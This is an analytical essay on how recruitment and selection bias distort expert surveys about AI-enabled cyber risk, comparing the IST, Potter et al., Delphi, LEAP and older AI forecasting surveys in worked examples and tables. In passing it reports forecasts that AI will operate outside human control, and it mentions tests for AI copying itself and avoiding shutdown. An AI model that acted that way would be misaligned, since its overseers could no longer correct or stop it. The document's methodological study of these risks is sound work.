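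In the example, concerned experts are 16 points above the profession's mean and the others are 4 points below it, so σ = √(0.2 × 16² + 0.8 × 4²) = 8 points. With 20 respondents out of 100,000, f = 0.0002 and √((1 − f)/f) ≈ 70.7. A gap of 9.3 points therefore requires a correlation of 9.3 / (70.7 × 8), or about 0.016.

The correlation of 0.017, which would be negligible in most research, is small here because only one expert in 5,000 takes part, so taking part is only weakly correlated with anything. Even a panel made up entirely of concerned experts, with a gap of 16 points, would have a correlation of just 0.028.

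Adding respondents doesn't reduce the bias if concerned people remain eight times as likely to take part. With 200 respondents, the square root in the formula drops from 70.7 to 22.3, which would shrink the bias if ρ stayed the same. But ρ rises to about 0.052, so the product is again 9.3 points. Reducing the bias requires changing how people enter the sample.

The square root is 1 if half the population takes part and falls to 0.1 only when 99% does. A nearly complete census can therefore tolerate some bias in who is missing, but, as *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) points out, a merely large sample has great difficulty overcoming even a small bias. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a large survey and supporting Donald Trump. With a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people,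 would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng warns that more data can make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

The invented panel does even worse by this standard. Its bias alone is 9.3 points, while the typical error from asking one randomly chosen expert is 8 points, the standard deviation of the answers. On average, one random expert would therefore give a better estimate of the profession's mean than a thousand people recruited this way.

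An organiser can use the formula to work out how large the bias would be under stated assumptions, but not to calculate the bias of a real panel, because ρ and σ depend on the answers that non-participants would have given. Even f is uncertain, since nobody knows how many cybersecurity experts there are.

### The effect on dates

Recruiting concerned experts also makes the forecast dates earlier. Suppose the concerned fifth of the profession splits evenly among 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030 and 2031, and the rest split evenly among 2030, 2032, 2034, 2036 and 2040. Some unconcerned experts would then give an earlier date than some concerned ones.

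Across the profession, each of the concerned group's dates accounts for 4% of the answers and each of the others' dates for 16%. As a result, 36% of experts answer 2031 or earlier and 52% answer 2032 or earlier, so the median is 2032. In the panel, two-thirds of the experts are concerned, so each of the concerned group's dates accounts for 13.3% of the answers and each of the others' dates for 6.7%. The median is then 2030, because 40% of the panel answer 2029 or earlier and 60% answer 2030 or earlier.

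A two-year difference could completely change a headline. "Most experts expect this by 2030" is true of the panel, where 60% expect it, but only 32% of the profession does. By Meng's formula, a correlation of less than 0.01 between taking part and answering "2030 or earlier" is enough to produce that gap.

The results depend on how much more likely the concerned are to take part:

| How many times as likely the concerned are to take part | Concerned share of panel | Mean probability | Median date |
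|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 20% | 14% | 2032 |
| 2 | 33% | 16.7% | 2032 |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 2030–31 |
| 8 | 67% | 23.3% | 2030 |
| 16 | 80% | 26% | 2030 |

Each increase in the share of concerned experts raises the mean risk estimate, while the median date stays the same at first and then jumps. Mild selection can therefore go unnoticed in the median, and a small further change in who takes part can then move it by a year or more. The effect has a limit, because recruitment can't produce answers that nobody in the profession would give. A panel made up entirely of concerned experts would have a mean of 30% and a median date of 2029.

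### Selection in the other direction

Some people's reasons for joining or avoiding a panel lower its estimate of the risk. Sceptics tired of hearing about AI catastrophes may be as keen to take part as worried people, since a survey lets them put their disagreement on record. A vendor of conventional security products has an interest in saying that those products still work, though a vendor of protection against AI attacks has an interest in saying that they don't.

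Intelligence analysts may know about attacks that no government has disclosed, but secrecy can prevent them from joining a panel, or from using what they know if they do join. A panel without this knowledge will underestimate the risk if the knowledge is alarming and overestimate it if the analysts know of strong defences. Halstead and Righetti limited their worm study to economic damage partly because estimates of economic damage depend less on classified information than estimates of political or other harms.

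If sceptics were also eager to take part, the panel's mean would move closer to the profession's, but the panel would underrepresent experts with views in between. The unconcerned experts in the probability example can be split into sceptics, who make up 10% of the profession and answer 3%, and a middle group, who make up 70% and answer 11%. The profession's mean is still 14%. If the sceptics are also eight times as likely to take part as the middle group, the panel's mean falls from 23.3% to 18.7%, which halves the gap. But the middle group then makes up only 23% of the panel, and readers would wrongly conclude that most of the profession belongs to one of two opposing camps.

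### Which results suffer most

Selection bias can especially distort the mean of damage forecasts, because a few answers can be hundreds of times larger than the rest. Suppose the unconcerned experts expect annual damage of $1, $2, $3, $5 or $10 billion, in equal shares, and the concerned experts expect $2, $3, $5, $10 or $500 billion, also in equal shares. With the same eightfold selection as before, the median rises from $3 billion in the profession to $5 billion in the panel, while the mean rises from $24 billion to $71 billion.

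Nearly all of that increase comes from the people who answer $500 billion, who make up 4% of the profession but 13% of the panel. On a panel of 20, each of them adds $25 billion to the mean, so the result depends heavily on whether one or three such people accept the invitation. The median is much steadier in this case because it does not depend on how far above the middle an answer lies. However, it can still shift substantially when selection changes which group is the majority, as the probability example showed.

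When a risk model multiplies several estimates together, the errors multiply too. If a worried panel puts each of three factors at 1.5 times its true value, the result is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times the true value. With five factors, it would be about 7.6 times. Each estimate would still seem reasonable when checked separately.

Errors compound like this only if they are in the same direction, and a probability already close to 100% can barely rise. The worm survey's risk model was less exposed because respondents supplied only two factors, capability and willingness. If both were 1.5 times too high, the result would be 2.25 times too high. Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat their estimates as order-of-magnitude guides. An error of 2.25 or even 3.4 times is tolerable for that purpose but too large for an insurer setting a premium.

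When uplift is expressed as a ratio between two scenarios, selection bias doesn't affect it if concern raises both estimates in the same proportion. The table shows three cases, with the panel selected as before. In each case, the concerned experts answer 30% and the others 10% for the scenario in which AI has the capability. Only the estimates for the scenario without the capability vary between cases.

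| How concern affects the answers | Concerned, without → with | Others, without → with | Ratio for the profession | Ratio for the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises both estimates in proportion | 10% → 30% | 3.3% → 10% | 3 | 3 |
| Raises only the estimate with the capability | 5% → 30% | 5% → 10% | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Raises the estimate without it more | 20% → 30% | 5% → 10% | 1.75 | 1.6 |

The middle row describes people who worry specifically about AI. They agree with their colleagues about today's risk, so a panel full of them exaggerates the uplift. The bottom row describes people who are pessimistic about cybersecurity in general. They already expect serious attacks and think AI makes the situation only somewhat worse, so a panel full of them understates the ratio.

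A panel can get the ratio right and still get the uplift in percentage points wrong. In the top row, the new capability adds 9.3 points to the risk according to the profession and 15.6 points according to the panel. Either group would give a government the same answer about whether AI will triple the risk. But if the government multiplied the added risk by the cost of an attack to decide how much to spend on defence, using the panel's estimate would make the result two-thirds too high.

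## Checking how a published survey found its experts

Nobody can read selection bias off a survey's results, because the results contain no answers from the people who stayed away. The methods section is a better place to look. These seven questions cover most of what a reader needs from it:

1. Whom did the organisers want to describe, and what rule decided who belonged to that group?
2. Who sent the invitations, and how did they find the people they invited?
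3. How many people received an invitation, how many started and how many finished?
4. How many respondents are cybersecurity specialists, and how many of those answered the cybersecurity questions?
5. Who paid for the survey, and did the people invited know?
6. What did respondents read or hear before they answered?
7. Did the organisers ask how worried respondents were about AI before asking for forecasts?

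A gap in the methods section doesn't prove that a survey is biased, but it leaves the reader unable to rule the problem out.

Three recent surveys show how much the answers can differ. IST surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines a review of tests and published research with a survey of people who work on AI and security. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025.

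### Whom each survey describes

A newspaper could fairly call all these respondents experts, but none of the three teams set out to describe cybersecurity experts as a whole.

IST wanted practitioners with significant experience in at least one field of national security, such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis, military planning or diplomacy. Of those who answered, 87% work or have worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They are a sensible group to ask how officials see AI, but a weaker guide to the views of security staff at a hospital or a bank.

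Saeri and colleagues defined experts as people with substantial knowledge or experience of the harms associated with AI. To qualify, a person needed either two years in a relevant role, for example at an AI laboratory or a think tank, or three substantive publications on AI governance and risk. A hospital security manager with twenty years of experience and no involvement in AI policy would probably have met neither criterion. The definition therefore excludes many cybersecurity experts before anyone sends an invitation. This is a serious problem for readers who take the answers to represent the cybersecurity profession, though not for those who only want to know what AI risk specialists think.

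Potter et al. state that their target was AI and security researchers and practitioners, the population closest to the profession. In practice, they wrote to colleagues working at the intersection of the two fields, a much smaller group.

### From the invitation to the last question

All three teams began with people they could already reach. IST used its professional networks, then followed up on participants' suggestions of other people. It sent 350 invitations, and 111 people (32%) completed the survey. The other 239 may have been busy, unable to discuss the subject, or unconvinced that AI matters much to their work. IST doesn't state how many of them started the survey but didn't finish it. It also doesn't separate the respondents it already knew from those suggested by other participants, who may have been less like its own contacts. It offered $150 for a 30-to-50-minute questionnaire,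 which gave people with little interest in AI some reason to answer.

Potter and colleagues emailed their contacts in universities and companies and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 129 people who opened it, 34 (26%) finished. That figure is similar to IST's but measures something else, because it leaves out people who received the forwarded email and ignored it. Nobody knows how many did. If 1,000 people received the survey (an invented figure), only 3.4% finished it.

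People also dropped out early. The most widely answered question on AI's effects got 46 responses, so more than 80 of the people who opened the survey never answered it. Most of them probably left at or near the first page, before the questionnaire's length could have tired them. They may have thought themselves unqualified, disliked the topic, or only wanted to see what the survey was. Those who continued had a stronger reason to do so, quite possibly an interest in AI.

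Saeri and colleagues recruited panellists for the Delphi study through four channels. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They invited 826 people through these two channels, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. They also approached people through professional networks and published a form on which anyone could volunteer. The other 109 panellists, 40% of the total, came through these last two channels, which have no response rate.

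A public sign-up form lets in qualified people the organisers don't know, which is an advantage over recruiting from their own contacts. But people have to care about the subject to fill it in, and Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who nominate themselves for surveys on AI risk may be systematically more concerned than experts in general.

Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three rounds. The researchers have put their data online, so an outsider could try to check whether the 58 who left had given different answers from those who stayed.

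The three teams also draw on overlapping groups of people. The Delphi study's 188 listed authors, many of whom took part as panellists, include Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the IST survey, and Malcolm Murray, who led the 2025 paper on quantitative AI risk modelling. Two of the IST survey's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, a partner in the worm survey. This overlap is not improper, since the field is small, but if two such surveys agree, the agreement may come from a shared community rather than independent judgments.

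### Finding the cybersecurity specialists

A survey can have many more respondents than cybersecurity experts. In the IST survey, 16% of the 111 respondents, or about 18 people, listed cybersecurity as an area of expertise. IST describes the 42 people who answered the optional cybersecurity section as "mostly cybersecurity experts", but even if all 18 answered it, they would make up less than half of that group.

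A possible explanation is that the 16% covers only respondents with government experience, as one chart's caption says. In that case, about 16 of the 97 current and former officials have this expertise, and there is no figure for the other 14 respondents. Even if every specialist answered the section, at least six of those 14 would have to be specialists for specialists to form a majority of the 42. IST may instead have counted anyone who felt qualified to answer. Either way, the published results don't show what the specialists alone thought.

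Potter and colleagues' respondents were closer to the subject but often new to it. Of the 43 who gave their experience in cybersecurity, 22 had three years or less (nine of them under a year), seven had between three and ten, and 14 had more than ten. They were more confident about AI, with 33 of 47 saying they were experts on, or very familiar with, large language models and AI agents. A panel like this may be quick to notice what new models can do, but it has less experience of how slowly organisations install patches or how criminals choose their victims.

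In the Delphi study, panellists chose their own areas of expertise from a list of 24 risks. Eighty-four claimed expertise in a category that covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. They can't all be counted as cybersecurity specialists, because an expert on biological weapons would tick the same box. The panellists also claimed expertise liberally. The figures that Saeri and colleagues give for each risk add up to 2,296 claims, or more than eight per person.

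The number of people answering varies from question to question in all three surveys, but for different reasons. Potter and colleagues assigned some questions to respondents at random, so that between 17 and 46 people answered each one. Such small groups make the results noisier, but random assignment doesn't add selection bias. IST's respondents, by contrast, chose whether to answer the cybersecurity section, and the Delphi panellists rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own specialities. Someone who has spent years on AI-enabled attacks may well have chosen the subject because it seemed dangerous.

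### Funders, briefings and earlier concern

IST ran its survey with the support and partnership of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST's policy makes its authors solely responsible for their conclusions, and there is no evidence that the funder altered any result.

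A funder that has no say in a survey's results can still affect who responds. An invitation that named the Future of Life Institute would have attracted people who share its worries and put off some who find them exaggerated. IST doesn't state whether its invitation named the institute, but it could easily clear this up by publishing the text.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank reviewed the design but had no influence on the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Two of the study's contributing authors work at the bank. The bank's name alone is less likely to attract worried experts than a campaigning organisation's name. Most of Potter's team work at two University of California campuses, and two members work at Google, which develops AI models.

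Respondents also read different material. Potter and colleagues described an imaginary network, with a web server, a database, internal users and known or unknown flaws, and asked when AI could carry out particular tasks on it unaided. This gave everyone the same scenario without arguing that AI is dangerous. Delphi panellists saw far more. In the later rounds they received charts of the group's ratings, other experts' comments and, for some questions, AI-written summaries of those comments. Such feedback is the purpose of a Delphi study, but it makes the final answers a poor record of what panellists believed when they joined.

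IST collected answers over eleven weeks, and in the middle of that period, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos 5. IST notes that some people answered before such events and others afterwards. Comparing the two groups would give a rough idea of how much a single release can change a panel's answers, although people who answer late may also differ in other ways from those who answer at once.

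None of the three teams recorded how concerned respondents were about AI before asking for their judgments. The closest measure in the IST survey is professional involvement. In addition to the 93% who had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, 85% work on AI's risks and opportunities as part of their jobs. IST also asked how the country should balance speed against safety in developing AI. 32% leaned towards safety, 29% leaned towards speed, and 38% chose a balance. This is some evidence that the panel was not uniformly alarmed, but the question came near the end of a long survey about risk, and no one has asked it of a random sample of national security officials for comparison.

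Delphi panellists chose, from 24 risks, the three that concerned them most. Their choices show which risks worry them more than others but not how worried they are overall, since someone who thinks all 24 are overblown can still name three.

### Whether AI will favour attackers

Answers about the near future are similar in two of the surveys. In the IST survey, 57% of those who answered the cybersecurity section expected AI to tilt the balance towards attackers, but 81% thought it would very likely improve every defensive capability on the list, from finding flaws to analysing malicious software. Their main fear was attacks that move faster than defenders can respond, which 70% placed among their top three challenges. About half (52%) called AI-assisted discovery and use of software flaws a critical risk.

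With 42 respondents, 57% is 24 people. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, so the true share could be slightly under half.

Potter and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 100, where 0 means that only attackers benefit from AI, 100 means that only defenders do, and 50 is parity. Thirty-five people answered for each period:

| Period | Mean score | Standard deviation |
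|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 34.2 | 25.3 |
| Within 5 years | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| Within 10 years | 49.8 | 26.0 |

On average, respondents expected attackers to gain first and defenders to catch up, but only the two-year score is clearly different from parity. Chance alone could move each mean by 7 to 9 points, enough to bring the five-year score up to 50. Respondents disagreed widely about the ten-year outlook. Some expected a decisive advantage for attackers and others for defenders, so the average came out roughly at parity. The standard deviation was 26.0, close to the figure of about 29 that would result if every score from 0 to 100 were equally common. Even for the next two years, about 29% expected defenders to come out ahead.

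The respondents' most common reason for favouring attackers was that an attacker needs to find only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. This is an old argument in security, and people can accept it without being very worried about AI. Over-recruiting people who are worried about AI may therefore distort this result less than it would distort estimates of the probability of a catastrophe. But Potter and colleagues make the same argument in their own analysis and recruited respondents through their colleagues, so the respondents' agreement with them adds little evidence that attackers have the advantage.

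### When AI will do the work unaided

The automation timelines in the same survey came from a six-point scale. On this scale, 1 means that AI can already do the task, 2 means that it will be able to within the next two years, 3 in three to five years, 4 in six to ten years, 5 in more than ten years, and 6 never.

| Task | Mean score | People answering |
|---|---|---|
| Write phishing messages and trick users into clicking | 1.4 | 22 |
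| Impersonate executives with deepfakes | 1.7 | 23 |
| Reverse-engineer complex software from its compiled code | 2.7 | 20 |
| Detect and block phishing messages reliably | 1.7 | 25 |
| Find the root causes of all vulnerabilities | 3.4 | 21 |
| Average of eight attacks on computer systems | 2.3 | varies |
| Average of nine defences of computer systems | 2.8 | varies |

Respondents expected AI to automate attacks sooner than defences, and Potter and colleagues found that the difference between the two system averages was too large to attribute to chance. Reading the average scores as dates is riskier. If half the respondents answered "already" and half answered "in three to five years", the mean would be 2, which stands for "in the next two years", an option none of them chose. The scale also puts "never" only one step beyond "longer than 10 years". Publishing the share of people who picked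 each option avoids both problems.

These forecasts date from 2025, before two OpenAI models broke into the simulated company network Zero Energy. They are now mainly useful as a record of what one group of specialists expected.

IST asked about AI in general, not about particular hacking tasks. Its median respondent expected "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all fields, by 2032, and 80% of respondents expected them by 2035. The median date for systems well beyond human level was 2038, although twenty people thought they would never arrive. The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%.

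IST notes that its dates are close to those of professional forecasters and takes this as a sign that different groups can see the same leap in capability. A simpler explanation is that people who work on AI policy read published forecasts, and some may have repeated them. The recruitment probably matters too, since someone who thinks transformative AI is forty years away has less reason to make a career of it. If so, 2032 is earlier than the date national security practitioners in general would give, but nobody can calculate from this survey how much earlier.

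Respondents also gave an early and a late date to show their uncertainty. Seventeen put the dates in an impossible order, such as a late date that fell before their central one. IST kept their central forecasts and dropped their early and late dates. These seventeen, about one in seven respondents, may have misunderstood the format. That is a reason not to rely on the exact years, though it isn't evidence about how respondents were selected.

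### A probability that mixes cyberattacks with other weapons

Saeri and colleagues obtained the most alarming figure of the three surveys. On average, panellists gave a 21% chance that cyberattacks and weapons involving AI will cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. Assuming practical, cost-effective measures, they gave a 12% chance. Catastrophic harm means, for example, more than a million deaths or financial losses of over $100 billion, which is about ten times the damage from NotPetya. This risk was also among the top three concerns of 27% of panellists, the highest share for any of the 24 risks.

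The 21% figure covers a category that includes chemical, biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as cyber risk, so quoting it as the risk of an AI cyber catastrophe is a misreading. Panellists gave one estimate for the whole category, and the cyber part cannot be separated out using the published results.

The range around the estimate, from 15% to 27.5%, describes how much the result would vary by chance between similar panels. It doesn't account for the possibility that recruitment favoured worried people. Suppose that 60% of the people who rated this risk came through the channels with a known response rate and gave it a 15% chance on average, while the other 40% gave it 30%. These figures are invented, but they would produce the published estimate of 21%. Reporting the estimates separately for each recruitment channel would show whether anything like this happened, and the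 researchers could do it without contacting any new experts.

### How organisers and journalists describe a sample

In the foreword to the IST survey, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, present the number of respondents as chosen to keep the group from being "overly biased in either direction". Sample size can't correct bias that comes from how the respondents were recruited.

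The survey's methods chapter acknowledges that the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue. Appendix C uses stronger wording, stating that the sample "is likely to" overrepresent them, along with people interested in the kinds of risk that IST works on. The appendix also cautions against generalising to other countries and notes that everyone saw the answer options in the same order, and that the 16 people who answered in an interview may have felt some pressure to give respectable answers. A reader who stops after the foreword will get nearly the opposite impression of the sample from one who reaches page 88.

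Few people who hear about a survey will read its appendix. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, called the IST report "a high-quality snapshot" of the fears and expectations behind AI policy debates. Its article leaves out how IST recruited its respondents and who supported the work. It gives the total of 111 respondents and reports that 57% thought AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. Most readers would conclude that about 63 people held this view, but only 24 did.

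### Four surveys side by side

The results in the last row are answers to different questions, so they can't be averaged or ranked. The worm survey's figure is also based on the assumption that AI has made powerful attack code much easier to build.

| | Halstead and Righetti | IST | Potter and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended respondents | Experts on cybersecurity and AI's effects on it, plus superforecasters | National security practitioners | AI and security researchers and practitioners | AI risk specialists |
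| Recruitment | Direct email invitations | Contacts and snowball sampling | Colleagues and snowball sampling | Database, nominations, contacts and self-nomination |
| People invited | 33 | 350 | Unknown; 129 opened the survey | 826 through two channels; unknown for the other two |
| People who took part | 21 in the first wave, 17 in the second | 111 | Up to 46 per question; 34 finished | 272; 214 finished all rounds |
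| Answers behind the cyber result | 8 experts | 42 | 35 | 84 |
| Organisers and supporters | GovAI, with the Forecasting Research Institute | IST, with the Future of Life Institute | University of California researchers and Google staff | MIT and University of Queensland, with Commonwealth Bank of Australia |
| Concern recorded before forecasts | No | No | No | No |
| Main cyber result | 41% chance of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026, given the new capability | 57% expect AI to favour attackers | Balance of 34.2 within two years, where 50 is parity | 21% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 from cyberattacks and other weapons |

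## Comparing the panel with people recruited differently

The most direct way to test whether recruitment changed a panel's answers is to put the same question to people recruited differently. Suppose a panel from the organisers' address book gives a 20% chance of a major AI-enabled attack, while people picked at random from a conference programme give 8%. If both groups saw the same wording and background material in the same month, recruitment is a likely reason for the gap.

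The reasoning is weaker when the groups also differ in knowledge or in practice with probabilities, which is the case when cybersecurity experts are compared with superforecasters or members of the public. Agreement between the groups isn't conclusive either, because worried people may have been more willing to take part in both.

Group averages can also differ by chance. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the means of two groups of eight can easily differ by up to 25 points without any bias. With 40 people in each group, the figure is about 11 points. Researchers can therefore detect only a very large bias with groups as small as those in the worm survey.

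### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel recruits

The Forecasting Research Institute has made comparisons of this kind since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). About once a month, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public answer the same questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe where the institute found them:

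| Group | Main sources | People listed or invited | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Most-cited AI authors, authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | Most-cited authors on technology and growth, an existing panel of prominent economists, conference attendees | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry staff | Contributors to leading AI models, technical staff at well-funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
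| Policy researchers | Think tanks that work on AI | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Superforecasters | A company's list of people with strong records | 67 | 60 | 90% |
| Public | People who had worked hard on the institute's earlier online studies | About 2,600, plus later additions | 1,400 | About half |

None of the expert lists is specific to cybersecurity, although some of the computer scientists may work on it. LEAP's "experts" can therefore serve as a comparison group for a cyber panel, but they don't represent the cybersecurity profession.

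The institute also asked invitees to recommend two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which added 172 invitees. This version of snowball sampling at least includes likely opponents among the invitees, though they may decline.

Because the institute started from lists, it could compare the people who joined with the people it had invited. The two groups had similar experience and academic prominence, but those who joined were more likely to have ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Murphy and colleagues defined ties broadly, including anyone who works on AI safety or catastrophic risks. People with such ties made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as other invitees.

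This is a rare measurement of how something close to concern relates to people's decision to join an AI forecasting panel. In the invented example of the concerned fifth, the mildest selection raised the mean risk estimate by less than three percentage points, and the selection measured here is slightly stronger. Part of the measured selection may be an artefact, because respondents could identify themselves as sympathisers and people who never replied could not. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents.

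Murphy and colleagues then weighted the responses so that the panel matched the invitees on these and other characteristics. The typical median didn't change, and the largest shift was 0.38 standard deviations. This is reassuring about the first three waves, which covered AI progress, science and adoption. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, on which people who work on AI safety are more likely to have different views from others. Weighting also doesn't correct bias within a category, for instance if worried economists with no ties to Effective Altruism were more likely to join than unworried ones.

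The four expert groups provide something close to a proper test of how recruitment affects forecasts, because the institute drew them from separate lists and asked them the same questions. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Economists were not consistently more sceptical about AI progress than the other groups, nor were industry staff consistently more optimistic. However, the groups are small, so the comparisons could miss moderate differences, and everyone in them had agreed to answer questions about AI every month.

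LEAP surveys the same experts on a regular schedule, which helps track how individuals change their minds but doesn't correct for the absence of those who declined at the start. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, credits LEAP with this tracking and lists selection bias among the known limits of expert surveys. The number of experts who completed the survey also fell by 23% between the first wave and the second.

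### What LEAP's groups said about harm in 2026

In the ninth wave, from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage). According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The causes forecasters most often had in mind were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

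The superforecasters gave a higher estimate than the experts, whereas one would expect a lower one if the experts' figure were high mainly because worried experts had joined. Non-response is unlikely to explain the superforecasters' higher estimate, since 60 of the 67 whom the institute originally invited took part. So a panel can produce a high estimate on this question without being full of people who joined because they were worried. Selection bias could still have affected the experts' figure, since a broader group of experts might have given 50% or 75%.

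Both groups thought that if such an event happened, it was as likely to come by 2035 as later. They disagreed slightly about how likely it was to happen at all.

The public's much lower figure is harder to interpret. It could mean that experts on AI risk overstate the danger, or that most people haven't thought about how easily an accident could pass a threshold of 50 deaths. In the first wave, the public predicted slower progress than the experts on most specific measures but gave a higher chance to a general scenario of rapid progress (26% against 23%), so it didn't simply expect less of AI across the board. Murphy and colleagues also split 832 members of the public by their accuracy on earlier questions. The more accurate half didn't consistently predict faster or slower progress, so forecasting skill doesn't obviously explain the gap.

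LEAP also asked for the losses from cyber-enabled crime that Americans will report to the FBI. In 2025 these came to nearly $21 billion, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert's forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

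Reported losses grew by roughly 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. The forecasts for 2031 imply growth of about 14% a year with slow progress and 22% with rapid progress. Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert expects losses to grow more slowly than they have recently. This is some evidence that the panel isn't alarmist, but it doesn't show that the panel is representative. The institute's summary gives these figures for experts only, so its readers can't compare the groups on the question closest to cyber risk.

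### A poll of four groups in 2012 and 2013

An older poll shows how a headline figure is affected when groups reply at very different rates. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups for the year by which there would be an even chance of AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how likely such AI was to have an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity, meaning an existential catastrophe.

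| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for an even chance | Mean chance of an extremely bad effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
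| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The forecasts are now of historical interest, but the bottom row shows how selection affected the result. The overall median was 2040, the same as for the AGI group alone, although the other three groups had medians of 2048 or later. People at the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied.

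Weighting the four groups' mean risk estimates by the number of replies gives 17%, close to the published 18%. Weighting them by the number of people invited gives about 12%, so differences in reply rates account for nearly a third of the estimate. This assumes that the people who didn't reply would have answered like the rest of their group, which nobody checked.

Müller and Bostrom expected the response rates to differ. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and the two of them had organised or hosted the AGI conferences, so people in those groups knew who was writing to them, while most people in the other two groups probably didn't. Müller and Bostrom also told everyone they invited that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, a subject that would have appealed to some researchers much more than others.

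The groups also differed in outlook. The AGI participants had committed themselves to building general AI, which is a reason to expect early dates from them even if everyone invited had responded. The philosophy group was often critical of claims that progress would be easy, and its median date was close to those of the Greek members and the most-cited authors. But these philosophers and theorists gave an extremely bad effect two to three times the probability that those other two groups did. Organisers therefore can't assume that a panel with typical dates also has typical views about danger.

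Reporting means instead of medians would have hidden the gap in dates. The mean year was 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the most-cited authors, because a few people in each group gave dates centuries away.

### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project with people recruited because they disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

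Eleven participants were concerned about AI and 11 were sceptics. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and members of the wider Effective Altruism community had suggested the concerned participants, who were all experts in the field. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
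| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

At the start, the concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics'. After eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, it was still about 170 times as high. Not all of that small change was due to argument, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

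Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, because each side could summarise the other's case. The two sides also didn't expect events in the next few years to settle their disagreement. They looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%.

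The 250-fold gap shows how much an organiser's contacts could matter when a question is about an extreme outcome. Someone who had asked only the same foundation staff for names could have reported in good faith that the median expert saw a 25% chance of existential catastrophe. The gap is not an estimate of the bias in an ordinary panel, since the institute chose these people because they disagreed.

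Forecasts from LEAP's broader expert panel suggest that answer is unusually high. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Both figures are far below 25%, even though this event is less extreme than an existential catastrophe and so should be more likely. The comparison is rough because the two projects are three years apart and LEAP's forecasts are conditional on the speed of AI progress.

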